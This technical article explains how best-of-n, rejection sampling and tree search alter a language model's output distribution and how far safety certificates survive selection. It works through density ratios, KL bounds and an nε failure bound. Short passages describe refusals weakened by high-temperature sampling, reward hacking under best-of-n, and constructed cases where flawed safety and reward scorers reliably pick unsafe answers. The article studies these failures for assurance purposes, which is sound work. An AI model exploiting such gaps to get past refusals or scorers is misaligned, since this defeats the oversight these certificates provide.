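# How best-of-n, rejection sampling and tree search affect guarantees about a language model's outputs

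## What a guarantee about a model covers and where selection enters

Best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling and tree search are methods for getting better answers out of a language model without retraining it. The system generates several complete or partial answers, and a scoring program decides which one the user receives. Guarantees about language models, such as "this model gives a dangerous answer at most once in a million responses", usually cover answers that come straight from the model, one per request. An operator who adds a selection step therefore has to work out how much of the guarantee still holds.

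### Outputs as draws from a distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The system draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each prompt therefore has its own probability distribution over outputs, and sending the same prompt twice draws twice from that distribution.

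A model's output distribution depends on its sampling settings as well as its weights. Most systems apply a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten them, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding, in which the system always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling, another common setting, keeps only the k most likely tokens. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) therefore defines a generator as a function of the prompt, the weights and the settings. Here, "base model" means a language model with its sampling settings fixed, which papers often call a "reference policy".

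Sampling settings can determine whether a failure appears. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran seven models on 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2.0, sampling preserved on average 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding. Refusals were less reliable across ten samples per prompt than in one. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the greedily refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal. Operators who select among several outputs need those outputs to differ, and raising the temperature is the obvious way to vary them. Doing so makes the output distribution different from the one that was tested, even before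 any selection takes place.

### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proved or statistically established statement about a model's output distribution, usually an upper limit on the probability of failure. For a prompt x, such a limit has the form P(F | x) ≤ ε, where the failure set F contains the outputs that must be rare and ε is a number. Nobody can list all of F, so a program decides which outputs belong to it, and the certificate is only as reliable as that program. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses three such programs: a match against 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a set of rules for insecure code, and a toxicity classifier.

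A guarantee's scope includes the sampling settings. Wadhwa and colleagues verify the raw distribution at temperature 1 and state as a limitation that "other decodings are not covered". *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of safety judges, which are models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. The certificate holds only if the generating model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same between certification and deployment. A deployment change that alters the certified distribution requires a new certificate.

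Certificates differ in the prompts they cover, and the strongest hold for every prompt, including those an attacker writes. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give one of these for systems that should stay on a single topic, such as a health-advice chatbot. They bound the probability of each output by a multiple of the probability that a small second model assigns to it. The second model is trained only on text about the topic and does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot influence it. However, the bound applies to each forbidden output separately. Bounding the total probability of forbidden outputs would require summing over all of F, which is intractable, and in practice they evaluate the bound on a finite dataset of off-topic responses. To illustrate the choice of ε, they consider a service that handles ten requests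 a second and whose owner can tolerate one off-topic response a year, which gives an ε of roughly 10⁻⁹.

Certificates this strong are hard to obtain for safety in general. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal states toward a region the method has learned to treat as safe, but it disclaims any worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would need a classifier that correctly judges the safety of the text for every possible prompt and output, and finite training data cannot supply one.

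The more common kind of guarantee holds on average over a distribution of prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), who present Lumos, a programming language for writing such specifications, give the example of a system whose response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. To check this, a tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the acceptable responses and computes a confidence interval. They settle for averages because there are too many possible prompts to test exhaustively, and some of them will cause failures.

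An average failure rate can hide large differences between prompts. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails once in a million draws, or that one prompt in a thousand fails once in a thousand draws and the rest never fail. In the second case, a user who keeps sending one of the bad prompts will see a failure about once in a thousand draws. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of a bad output separately for each prompt and finds that the risk is often concentrated in the few worst prompts. Test sets hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so the test may well miss the worst prompts in use. The paper therefore extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The method forecasts well, but in the main experiment it underestimated the worst-prompt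 risk 34% of the time, so its forecasts cannot serve as upper limits.

### Proofs and tests

Certificates also differ in how they are established. A test-based certificate comes with a confidence level, and a small ε requires many samples. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for counts of successes and failures. If n independent draws contain no failure, its upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 5.3 million draws without a failure on one prompt, and each additional prompt needs the same number. Testing can cover a list or distribution of prompts, but it cannot by itself cover every prompt.

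A proof gives limits that hold with certainty instead of at a confidence level, but those limits can be far apart. Wadhwa and colleagues build a tree of partial outputs for one prompt and always extend the most likely unfinished one. The total probability of finished outputs that pass the check is a lower limit on the probability of passing. Adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives an upper limit, and both limits are valid whenever the search stops. In their tests on toxicity, with responses of at most 32 tokens, the average limits for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B were 0.566 and 0.786. These limits are enough to show that many prompts are risky, but they are much too far apart to support a claim about a one-in-a-million risk.

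Proofs about averages also exist for very small models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer networks trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 0.9992 over 151 networks. A much shorter proof, based on how the network computes its answer, guaranteed an accuracy of only at least 0.953, and an even shorter one guaranteed at least about 0.70.

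Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two approaches. They draw 300 prompts from a distribution of adversarial prompts, prove limits for each one, and then treat the prompts as a statistical sample. For each of five models, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their email-leak distribution have more than a one-in-ten chance of producing a leaked address.

### Selecting among candidates

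A candidate is one complete output drawn from the base model before selection. A scorer ranks candidates or accepts and rejects them. Some scorers are reward models, which are networks trained to give any answer a numerical score, typically using human judgements of which of two answers is better. Others are verifiers, which check a more definite property, as a unit test does for code or a proof checker does for a formal proof. The two categories overlap in practice, since many systems for mathematics use a learned verifier that only estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

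Best-of-n draws n independent candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to train language models, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model in best-of-n as a reranker that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Best-of-n is therefore easy to add to almost any model, including one that the operator can reach only through a paid interface.

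Rejection sampling draws candidates one after another and returns the first that passes a test. Welleck and colleagues give the example of drawing outputs until one is valid JSON. The loop may never end unless the operator caps the number of tries, and the operator must then decide what to return if every try fails. In statistics, the term covers a broader procedure that accepts each candidate with some probability, and the yes-or-no test is the special case where that probability is always 0 or 1.

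Tree search selects among outputs before they are complete. The base model proposes several next steps (such as the next line of a proof), a scorer estimates how promising each partial output is, and the search continues from the better ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs at each step. Monte Carlo tree search simulates continuations to see how they turn out, and divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has hardly tried. This can take a lot of computation. For example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move.

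None of these methods changes the model's weights, and best-of-n returns only outputs that the base model itself produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that best-of-n therefore cannot return anything the base model would never write. It can return outputs that the base model rarely writes, and how easily it finds one depends on that output's probability under the base model and on the number of draws.

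### Measuring how far selection moves the distribution

After selection, the system's outputs follow a new distribution, called the selected distribution. An output's density ratio is its probability under the selected distribution divided by its probability under the base model. A ratio of 1 means that selection has not changed the output's probability.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example in which a model has two possible answers, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer prefers A. Best-of-2 has four equally likely pairs of answers: AA, AB, BA and BB. The system returns B only when both answers are B, so the probability of returning A rises to 3/4 and the probability of returning B falls to 1/4.

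| Answer | Base model | After best-of-2 | Density ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 0.405 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.693 |

The KL divergence summarizes the last column in one number, the average logarithm of the density ratio, weighted by how often the system returns each answer after selection. Here it is 3/4 × 0.405 − 1/4 × 0.693, or about 0.13 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the output distribution. With n candidates instead of two, the probability of A is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, from below as n grows. This limit is low because A's probability starts at one half and can at most double, whereas a probability that starts at one in a million can grow by a much larger factor.

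A certificate concerns a set of outputs, so the relevant measure is the amplification factor, which is the failure probability after selection divided by the base model's failure probability. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and best-of-2 uses a scorer that prefers A. If B is the dangerous answer, the amplification factor is 1/2. If A is the dangerous answer and the scorer mistakenly prefers it, the factor is 3/2. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats in both cases, because it does not depend on which answer is harmful.

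### A one-in-a-million model behind best-of-16

Suppose an operator holds a certificate that a base model fails with probability at most one in a million on any prompt, with the failure set F, weights, system prompt, temperature and length limit all fixed. This is a stronger guarantee than the methods above provide for open-ended text. Assuming it means that any later problem cannot result from a weak certificate or from users' prompts differing from the test set.

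The operator then deploys the model with best-of-16. For each request, the system draws sixteen independent candidates at exactly the certified settings, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. At ten requests a second, the service answers about 315 million requests a year. If users received direct samples, a model exactly at its certified limit would fail about 315 times a year on average. With best-of-16, the base model instead writes about five billion candidates a year. The certificate limits how often a candidate falls in F, but it doesn't cover which candidate the reward model will rank first. What can the operator now claim about the answers users receive?

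## How best-of-n and rejection sampling change the output distribution

To extend the certificate to the best-of-16 service, the operator needs to express each output's probability after selection in terms of the base model's probabilities. Best-of-n and rejection sampling both have exact formulas for this, which can be derived in a few lines.

### The probability of an output under best-of-n

For a given prompt, suppose the scorer gives every output a different score. For an output y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. (F on its own denotes the failure set.) The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the base model's probability of producing y.

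Beirami and colleagues turn the problem into one about random points on a line. Lay all possible outputs side by side along the interval from 0 to 1, in order of score with the lowest on the left, and give each a segment as wide as its probability. The output y then occupies the segment from F⁻(y) to F(y). Drawing from the base model amounts to dropping a point uniformly at random on the interval and returning the output whose segment it hits. Best-of-n drops n points, and because the segments lie in order of score, the winner is the output under the rightmost point. That point lies at or to the left of a position t only if all n points do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The probability that it falls in y's segment, and so the probability that the system returns y, is

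F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

One of their examples has three possible answers, with base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from the worst score to the best. Under best-of-4 the formula gives:

| Answer | Base model | F⁻ to F | After best-of-4 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.648 | 1.08 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.344 | 3.44 |

The middle answer gains from the worst one about as much as it loses to the best one, so its probability hardly moves.

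The density ratio is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ divided by F(y) − F⁻(y), which equals the sum of n terms F(y)^(n−1) + F(y)^(n−2)·F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(n−1). No term exceeds 1, so the ratio is at most n. A long answer from a language model usually has a very small probability, so F⁻(y) and F(y) are nearly equal and every term is close to u^(n−1), where u is the score quantile. For this reason, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) treat the scores as continuous in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, which makes the density ratio exactly n·u^(n−1).

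The ceiling of n has a simpler proof that does not depend on the scorer. The system can return y only if at least one of the n candidates is y, and the probability of that is at most n times the base probability. The ceiling therefore holds even if the scorer is broken or adversarial, as long as the system draws n independent candidates and returns one of them. *ExpBoN* (2026) uses a similar argument for a variant that adds random noise to every score. Since the candidates are interchangeable, the density ratio of y is n times the probability that a given candidate is selected when it is y, and this probability is at most 1.

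When scores are continuous, best-of-16 sampling makes an output with the base model's median score about 2,000 times less likely. An output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and one at the 99th percentile 13.8 times as likely. The ratio reaches 16 only at the very top. Only outputs that score in the top 17% of the base model's distribution become more likely, and half of all returned answers come from the top 4.2%.

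Ties change the formula slightly. If several outputs share a score and the system picks among tied winners at random, or keeps whichever it drew first, the tied group behaves like a single output and each member has the group's density ratio. Ties matter most when the scorer is a verifier that only passes or fails outputs. If a share w of the base model's outputs pass, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each passing output by (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w and that of each failing output by (1 − w)^(n−1).

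### Rejection sampling with and without a cap

With a pass-or-fail test, rejection sampling saves draws by stopping at the first success. Let w now be the acceptance rate, the probability that one draw from the base model passes. The system returns a passing output y on try k if it rejects k − 1 candidates and then draws y, which has probability (1 − w)^(k−1) times the base probability of y. Summing over all k gives 1/w times the base probability. So every passing output has the same density ratio, 1/w, and every failing output has ratio 0. The average number of tries is also 1/w.

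A cap of T tries cuts the sum off after T terms, and the ratio for accepted outputs falls to

(1 − (1 − w)^T)/w.

This is the same expression as for best-of-T with a pass/fail verifier, because both systems return a passing output whenever at least one of T draws passes. The ratio never exceeds T or 1/w. With w = 0.1, it is 3.4 for a cap of 4 tries, 8.1 for a cap of 16 and 10 with no cap. With w = 0.001, it is 15.9 for a cap of 16 and 1,000 with no cap.

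The acceptance rate w depends on the prompt, so an uncapped rejection sampling loop is harder to certify than best-of-n. Best-of-16 can multiply an output's probability by at most 16 on any prompt, including one written by an attacker. An uncapped loop can multiply it by up to 1/w, and nothing in the procedure keeps w from being close to zero on some prompts. The operator would have to establish a lower bound on w for every prompt the certificate covers, or cap the number of attempts.

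The cap lowers the ratio only because the system sometimes accepts no output, which happens with probability (1 − w)^T. If the operator counts only requests that ended in an accepted output, the ratio is 1/w again, whatever the cap. Error rates per answered request and per request therefore need different formulas, whose results differ by a factor of 63 at w = 0.001 and T = 16.

The output distribution also includes whatever the system returns after rejecting all T candidates. If it returns the last candidate, each rejected output has a density ratio of (1 − w)^(T−1) relative to the base model. If it returns a fixed refusal message, that message may have a very large density ratio, since the base model might almost never write those exact words, but this is harmless if the message is outside the failure set.

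A third possibility is to return the best of the rejected candidates. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The system drew up to four continuations, returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, and returned the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. According to a second classifier, the probability of at least one toxic text among 25 returned continuations fell from 0.87 to 0.31 on prompts labelled toxic, and from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts. The resulting distribution combines the formulas for rejection sampling and best-of-n. If w is the probability that a single draw passes, each passing output has its original probability multiplied by (1 − (1 − w)⁴)/w. Each failing output has its best-of-4 probability, because the system returns it only when all four draws fail and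 it has the lowest score.

### The KL bound

The density ratio under best-of-n never exceeds n, so its logarithm never exceeds log n, and neither does the average logarithm, which is the KL divergence. That bound is loose, because most of the returned outputs have a ratio well below n. Averaging properly gives

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

For continuous scores, the KL divergence is the average log ratio, computed as an integral over score quantiles. The winner's quantile u has density n·u^(n−1), so its log ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Integration by parts shows that the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1 equals minus the integral of u^(n−1), so log u averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

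A real model's outputs are discrete, so each output y covers a segment of quantiles, and its density ratio r is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that segment. The segment contributes r·log r times its width to the KL divergence. Since r·log r is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), so each segment contributes no more than the continuous formula assigns to it. Summing over all the segments proves the bound. Beirami and colleagues give an equivalent proof and also identify how much the inequality loses. In each segment, the loss is the probability that best-of-n returns that output, times the KL divergence between n·u^(n−1), normalized over that segment, and the uniform distribution on it.

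| n | log n | KL bound (nats) | Quantile above which outputs gain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 0.94 |
| 1000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.993 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 64 quadruples the compute needed for an answer but adds only 1.34 nats to the bound. The bound holds for each prompt with any scorer, so it also holds on average over any distribution of prompts.

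### An upper bound long quoted as an equality

For several years, papers gave log n − (n − 1)/n as the actual KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues list examples from 2020 onward, including Stiennon and colleagues' work on learning to summarize from human feedback, Hilton and Gao's note on measuring Goodhart's law, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling laws for reward-model overoptimization. Researchers used the formula to plot quality against drift from the base model. It was convenient because they could calculate the drift from n alone instead of measuring it.

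Beirami and colleagues published the model with two equally likely answers, A and B, as a counterexample at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Its true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.693 nats, so the formula's error grows without limit as n increases. At n = 2, the true divergence is 0.13 and the formula gives 0.19. The two values are 0.693 and 1.84 at n = 16, and 0.693 and 5.91 at n = 1000.

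The mistake was mostly harmless to the earlier results. Best-of-n had drifted less than the published curves indicated, so its true trade-off was at least as good as reported. Operators can still use the formula as an upper bound on KL. It fails as a measurement, for instance when someone uses it to calculate the KL of best-of-n in order to compare it with a fine-tuned model "at equal KL".

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a second proof, which covers tied scores and infinite sets of outputs and makes the condition for equality explicit. It starts from an exponential random variable E, whose probability of being at most x is 1 − e^(−x). A non-decreasing function T converts E to a uniform quantile and then to the base model's score at that quantile, so T(E) has the same distribution as the base model's scores. Because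 T preserves order, applying the same function to the largest of n independent copies of E gives the distribution of the best of n scores.

The data processing inequality guarantees that passing two random variables through the same function, even a randomized one, cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Mroueh applies it first to the step from exponentials to scores and then to the step from scores to outputs, where the randomized function draws an output from among those with the given score. The divergence between outputs is therefore at most the divergence between the maximum of n exponentials and a single exponential. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns that divergence into the integral above, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The same argument also bounds other divergences, some of which are more informative about rare failures than KL is.

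Equality holds if neither step loses information. In Mroueh's theorem, this requires that every output has its own score, that there are infinitely many outputs, and that the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so for n of 2 or more its true divergence is strictly below the formula. The gap depends on the model, the prompt and the scorer.

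### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a base probability above δ. The formula is therefore accurate whenever n² times the largest output probability is far below 1, a condition that earlier derivations left unstated. For n = 16, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about one in 48,000. They also prove a tighter bound that replaces δ with the sum of the squared output probabilities. That sum is the probability that two draws from the base model are identical, so the tighter bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n candidates. If an operator finds that the candidates for a prompt almost never include duplicates, the formula is close to the true divergence.

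The condition is stricter than necessary. In experiments with equally likely outputs, the true divergence followed the formula closely while n was small compared with the number of outputs L, and leveled off around n = L. With L = 10,000 and n = 1,000, n²δ is 100, yet the formula is off by only about 0.0004 nats.

Both results assume that no two outputs have the same score. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence even if the candidates are all different, because thousands of distinct programs can pass the same unit tests and so get the same score. If 20% of outputs pass and the system chooses among passing ones at random, the KL divergence is at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. The two-answer model is the same case with a pass rate of one half.

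For reward models without ties, the formula becomes loose when the base model writes the top-scoring output fairly often. Let ε be the base model's probability of writing that output. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the system returns it almost every time. The true divergence then settles at log(1/ε) while the formula's value keeps growing, so the gap widens roughly as log(nε).

The divergence may not approach that limit smoothly. One of Beirami and colleagues' constructed examples has five outputs, of which the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the others share the rest equally. The divergence first levels off, because for moderate n the system nearly always returns the second-best output. It rises again at around n = 10,000, when the samples are likely to include the best output. At n = 1,000 the true divergence is 1.82 nats, against 5.91 from the formula, yet the best output is already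 952 times as likely as before, close to the maximum of 1,000. Even a correctly measured KL divergence can therefore be small when the probability of some output has changed greatly.

Welbl and colleagues noticed a related weakness in loss per token, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token. They observed that filtering with a minimum acceptance rate of ε cannot raise this loss by more than log(1/ε) divided by the number of tokens in the text, whatever the classifier does. For a text of 500 tokens and an acceptance rate of 1%, the limit is 0.009, while their unfiltered model had a loss of about 2.4. Even a classifier that flagged every text about female actors as toxic would therefore barely raise the loss.

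### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence requires the score and probability of every possible output, which is out of reach for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base model's probability of the answer that the system returned. Call it ε. The estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ · (log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε).

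The expression treats the returned answer as the highest-scoring output, with a segment of width ε at the right end of the line, and treats everything to its left as continuous. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n. When nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε), the value at which the true divergence levels off. In the two-answer model at n = 16, it gives 0.693, matching the exact value to three decimals.

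The expression is a proved upper bound on the KL divergence if ε is the probability of the highest-scoring of all possible outputs, but an operator usually does not know which output that is. For the version that uses the returned answer, Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the average over many runs is still an upper bound. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture. This estimate is never above the old formula, but it varies a lot between runs if a rare high-scoring output appears in only some batches. It is suitable for monitoring and research comparisons, but a certificate should use the old formula or the proved version.

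The estimator was tested on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at temperature 1 with four hand-picked prompts. The tests used two scorers, one that gave higher scores to answers the model was more likely to produce and one that gave higher scores to shorter answers. For prompts with little room for variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at around 20 candidates. The estimator stayed very close to the tighter upper bound, which was calculated by estimating the top output's probability from 100 samples. The old formula is less loose for prompts that allow many possible answers, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. A deployed system that uses the same n for every request can therefore have quite different KL divergences on different requests.

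Estimators with stronger guarantees exist for soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, with odds that increase with its score. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit in which the top-scoring candidate is always picked. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an estimator whose expected value is an upper bound on the divergence for a finite number of candidates.

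For uncapped rejection sampling, all accepted outputs have the ratio 1/w, so the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w). Beirami and colleagues found an unbiased estimator that uses only M, the number of tries the system needed. It equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first candidate passed, so a request that took five tries contributes 2.08 nats. An operator can estimate log(1/w) by averaging these values over repeated runs of a prompt, without access to the model's probabilities.

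### Win rate for a given KL divergence

Operators accept a shift in the distribution to get better answers. A common measure of the benefit is the win rate, the probability that an answer from the selected distribution outscores a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. For best-of-n the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The fresh draw and the n candidates are n + 1 independent draws from the same model, so if no scores tie, the fresh draw is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate. In the two-answer model it never exceeds 0.75, however large n is, because half of all fresh draws are A, which the selected answer can only tie.

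Threshold rejection accepts the first candidate whose score is in the top share w of the base distribution. Its win rate against a fresh draw from that distribution is 1 − w/2, because the accepted answer beats every draw below the threshold and, on average, half of those above it.

Best-of-n and rejection sampling can be compared at equal KL divergence. Gui and colleagues derived the highest win rate that any distribution can reach at a given divergence. The optimal distribution's density ratio is proportional to e^(cu), where u is the score quantile and the permitted divergence determines the constant c. The following values are for continuous scores, with the rejection threshold set so that both methods have the same KL divergence.

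| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate | Threshold win rate | 1/w for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.735 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.920 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 23.9 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9986 | 368 |

Best-of-n is almost exactly optimal by this standard, and from n = 16 on, the difference no longer shows in three decimals. Threshold rejection does somewhat worse but needs fewer draws. It takes 1/w tries on average, or about 6 per answer, compared with 16 for best-of-16. With an average budget of 16 draws, it would reach a win rate of 0.969 at a divergence of 2.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend best-of-n for staying close to the base model and consider threshold rejection better for raising the score on a fixed computing budget.

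The last column is also the largest density ratio, which matters for carrying over a certificate, and the ranking reverses on this measure. At 1.84 nats, best-of-16 can make an output 16 times as likely and the optimal distribution about 17 times, while the threshold rule can make it at most 6.3 times as likely. No rule can have a smaller maximum at that divergence, because the divergence is the average log ratio and the largest log ratio is at least as big. The two are equal only if all returned outputs have the same ratio, as they do under a threshold. The comparison assumes that the operator can set the threshold at the right quantile for every prompt. A single fixed score would give a different w, and a different ceiling, for each prompt.

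A win rate is also only as reliable as the scorer that decides the wins. If the reward model scores wrong answers higher than right ones, best-of-n is near-optimal at selecting wrong answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyze best-of-n with win rate as the objective. They find that it remains open to reward hacking, in which the system returns outputs that score well without being good, and they propose a variant that provably avoids this.

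### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The usual alternative to selection is to fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, maximizing the expected score while limiting the KL divergence from the base model. Ideally, this training multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly the score counts. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n approaches this ideal distribution as outputs grow longer. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently, that the score is a sum of token scores, and that the number of candidates, n, grows exponentially with length. In their example, with 0.11 nats per token and 10 tokens, n is about 3, and best-of-3 comes very close to the ideal distribution. At the same rate, a 500-token answer would need about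 10²⁴ candidates.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the assumption of independent tokens. They let each step depend on the preceding context and the score be a sum of local terms. They proved that the KL divergence between the output distributions of best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning, divided by the length, goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than the length. For single-step outputs, they proved that the two methods, matched for KL divergence from the base model, have identical output distributions if and only if the shortfall from the highest possible score is exponentially distributed.

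In the example with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the optimal distribution have nearly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, although the two distributions can be far apart. Two systems with the same win rate and KL divergence may therefore differ in how often they return a particular dangerous answer.

A common way to save computation is to fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-n, so that one draw replaces n. Gui and colleagues do this by training on the best and worst of each batch of candidates. If the imitation were perfect, the density ratio would still be at most n, meaning that no output would become more than n times as likely. But a trained network only approximates its target, and the training doesn't prevent it from exceeding this bound by a wide margin. The bound therefore applies to a system that actually draws n candidates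 from the certified model, and a fine-tuned imitation needs its own certificate.

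## Which guarantees survive selection, and at what price

The operator of the best-of-16 service can claim that users see a failure at most 16 times in a million responses. The claim holds for any reward model, even one that an attacker built to prefer failures. This bound is 16 times weaker than the original certificate, so at ten requests a second it allows about 5,000 failures a year instead of 315.

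### A bound for any selection rule

Suppose the base model fails with probability at most ε on a given prompt, and the system draws n independent candidates and returns one of them. The user can see a failure only if at least one candidate is a failure. All n candidates avoid the failure set with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

P(the system returns a failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the nε bound for any selection rule, however its choice depends on the candidates. For the system to return candidate j and fail, candidate j must itself be a failure, which has probability at most ε. Adding up the n cases gives a failure probability of at most nε. The rule may use random numbers, compare the candidates with one another as a majority vote does, or even use the failure set to pick a failing candidate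 whenever there is one.

This proof requires only that each candidate, taken alone, follows the certified distribution. The nε bound therefore covers samplers that deliberately make the candidates differ, as long as they leave each candidate's distribution unchanged. It doesn't cover a system that edits or merges candidates, because the result is no longer a draw from the base model. It also doesn't cover a search that uses scores to decide what to generate next.

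Some systems draw a varying number of candidates. If such a system decides when to stop by looking only at the candidates drawn so far, the expected number of failures it draws is the single-draw failure rate ε times the expected number of draws (Wald's identity). The probability of returning a failure cannot exceed that product, so selection multiplies the failure rate by at most the average number of candidates drawn for that prompt. Uncapped rejection sampling with acceptance rate w draws 1/w candidates on average, so its limit is ε/w, which matches the density ratio of 1/w derived earlier.

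To keep the original one-in-a-million limit after best-of-16, an operator must certify the base model to one in 16 million. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, that takes about 85 million failure-free draws per prompt instead of 5.3 million. The confidence level stays the same, because multiplying ε by n adds no statistical uncertainty.

### Systems that reach the bound

No better bound holds for every scorer. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study systems that filter candidates with a safety model and then return the remaining candidate with the highest reward. They construct a base model that gives an unsafe answer with probability ε and a safe answer otherwise. The safety model wrongly accepts the unsafe answer, and the reward model wrongly ranks it first. The system therefore returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears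 among the n candidates, which happens with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Both scorers in this example look accurate on average. They make mistakes only on the unsafe answer, so their root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, each scorer's root-mean-square error is a thousandth of its error on the unsafe answer. Yet with three million candidates, the system would return the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

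Block and Polyanskiy give a partial converse. If a target distribution makes no output more than M times as likely as the base model does, rejection sampling with M·log(1/δ) candidates reproduces it exactly, except with probability δ. For M = 16 and δ = 1%, 74 candidates are enough. Choosing among independent candidates therefore imposes little restriction beyond a ceiling on the density ratio.

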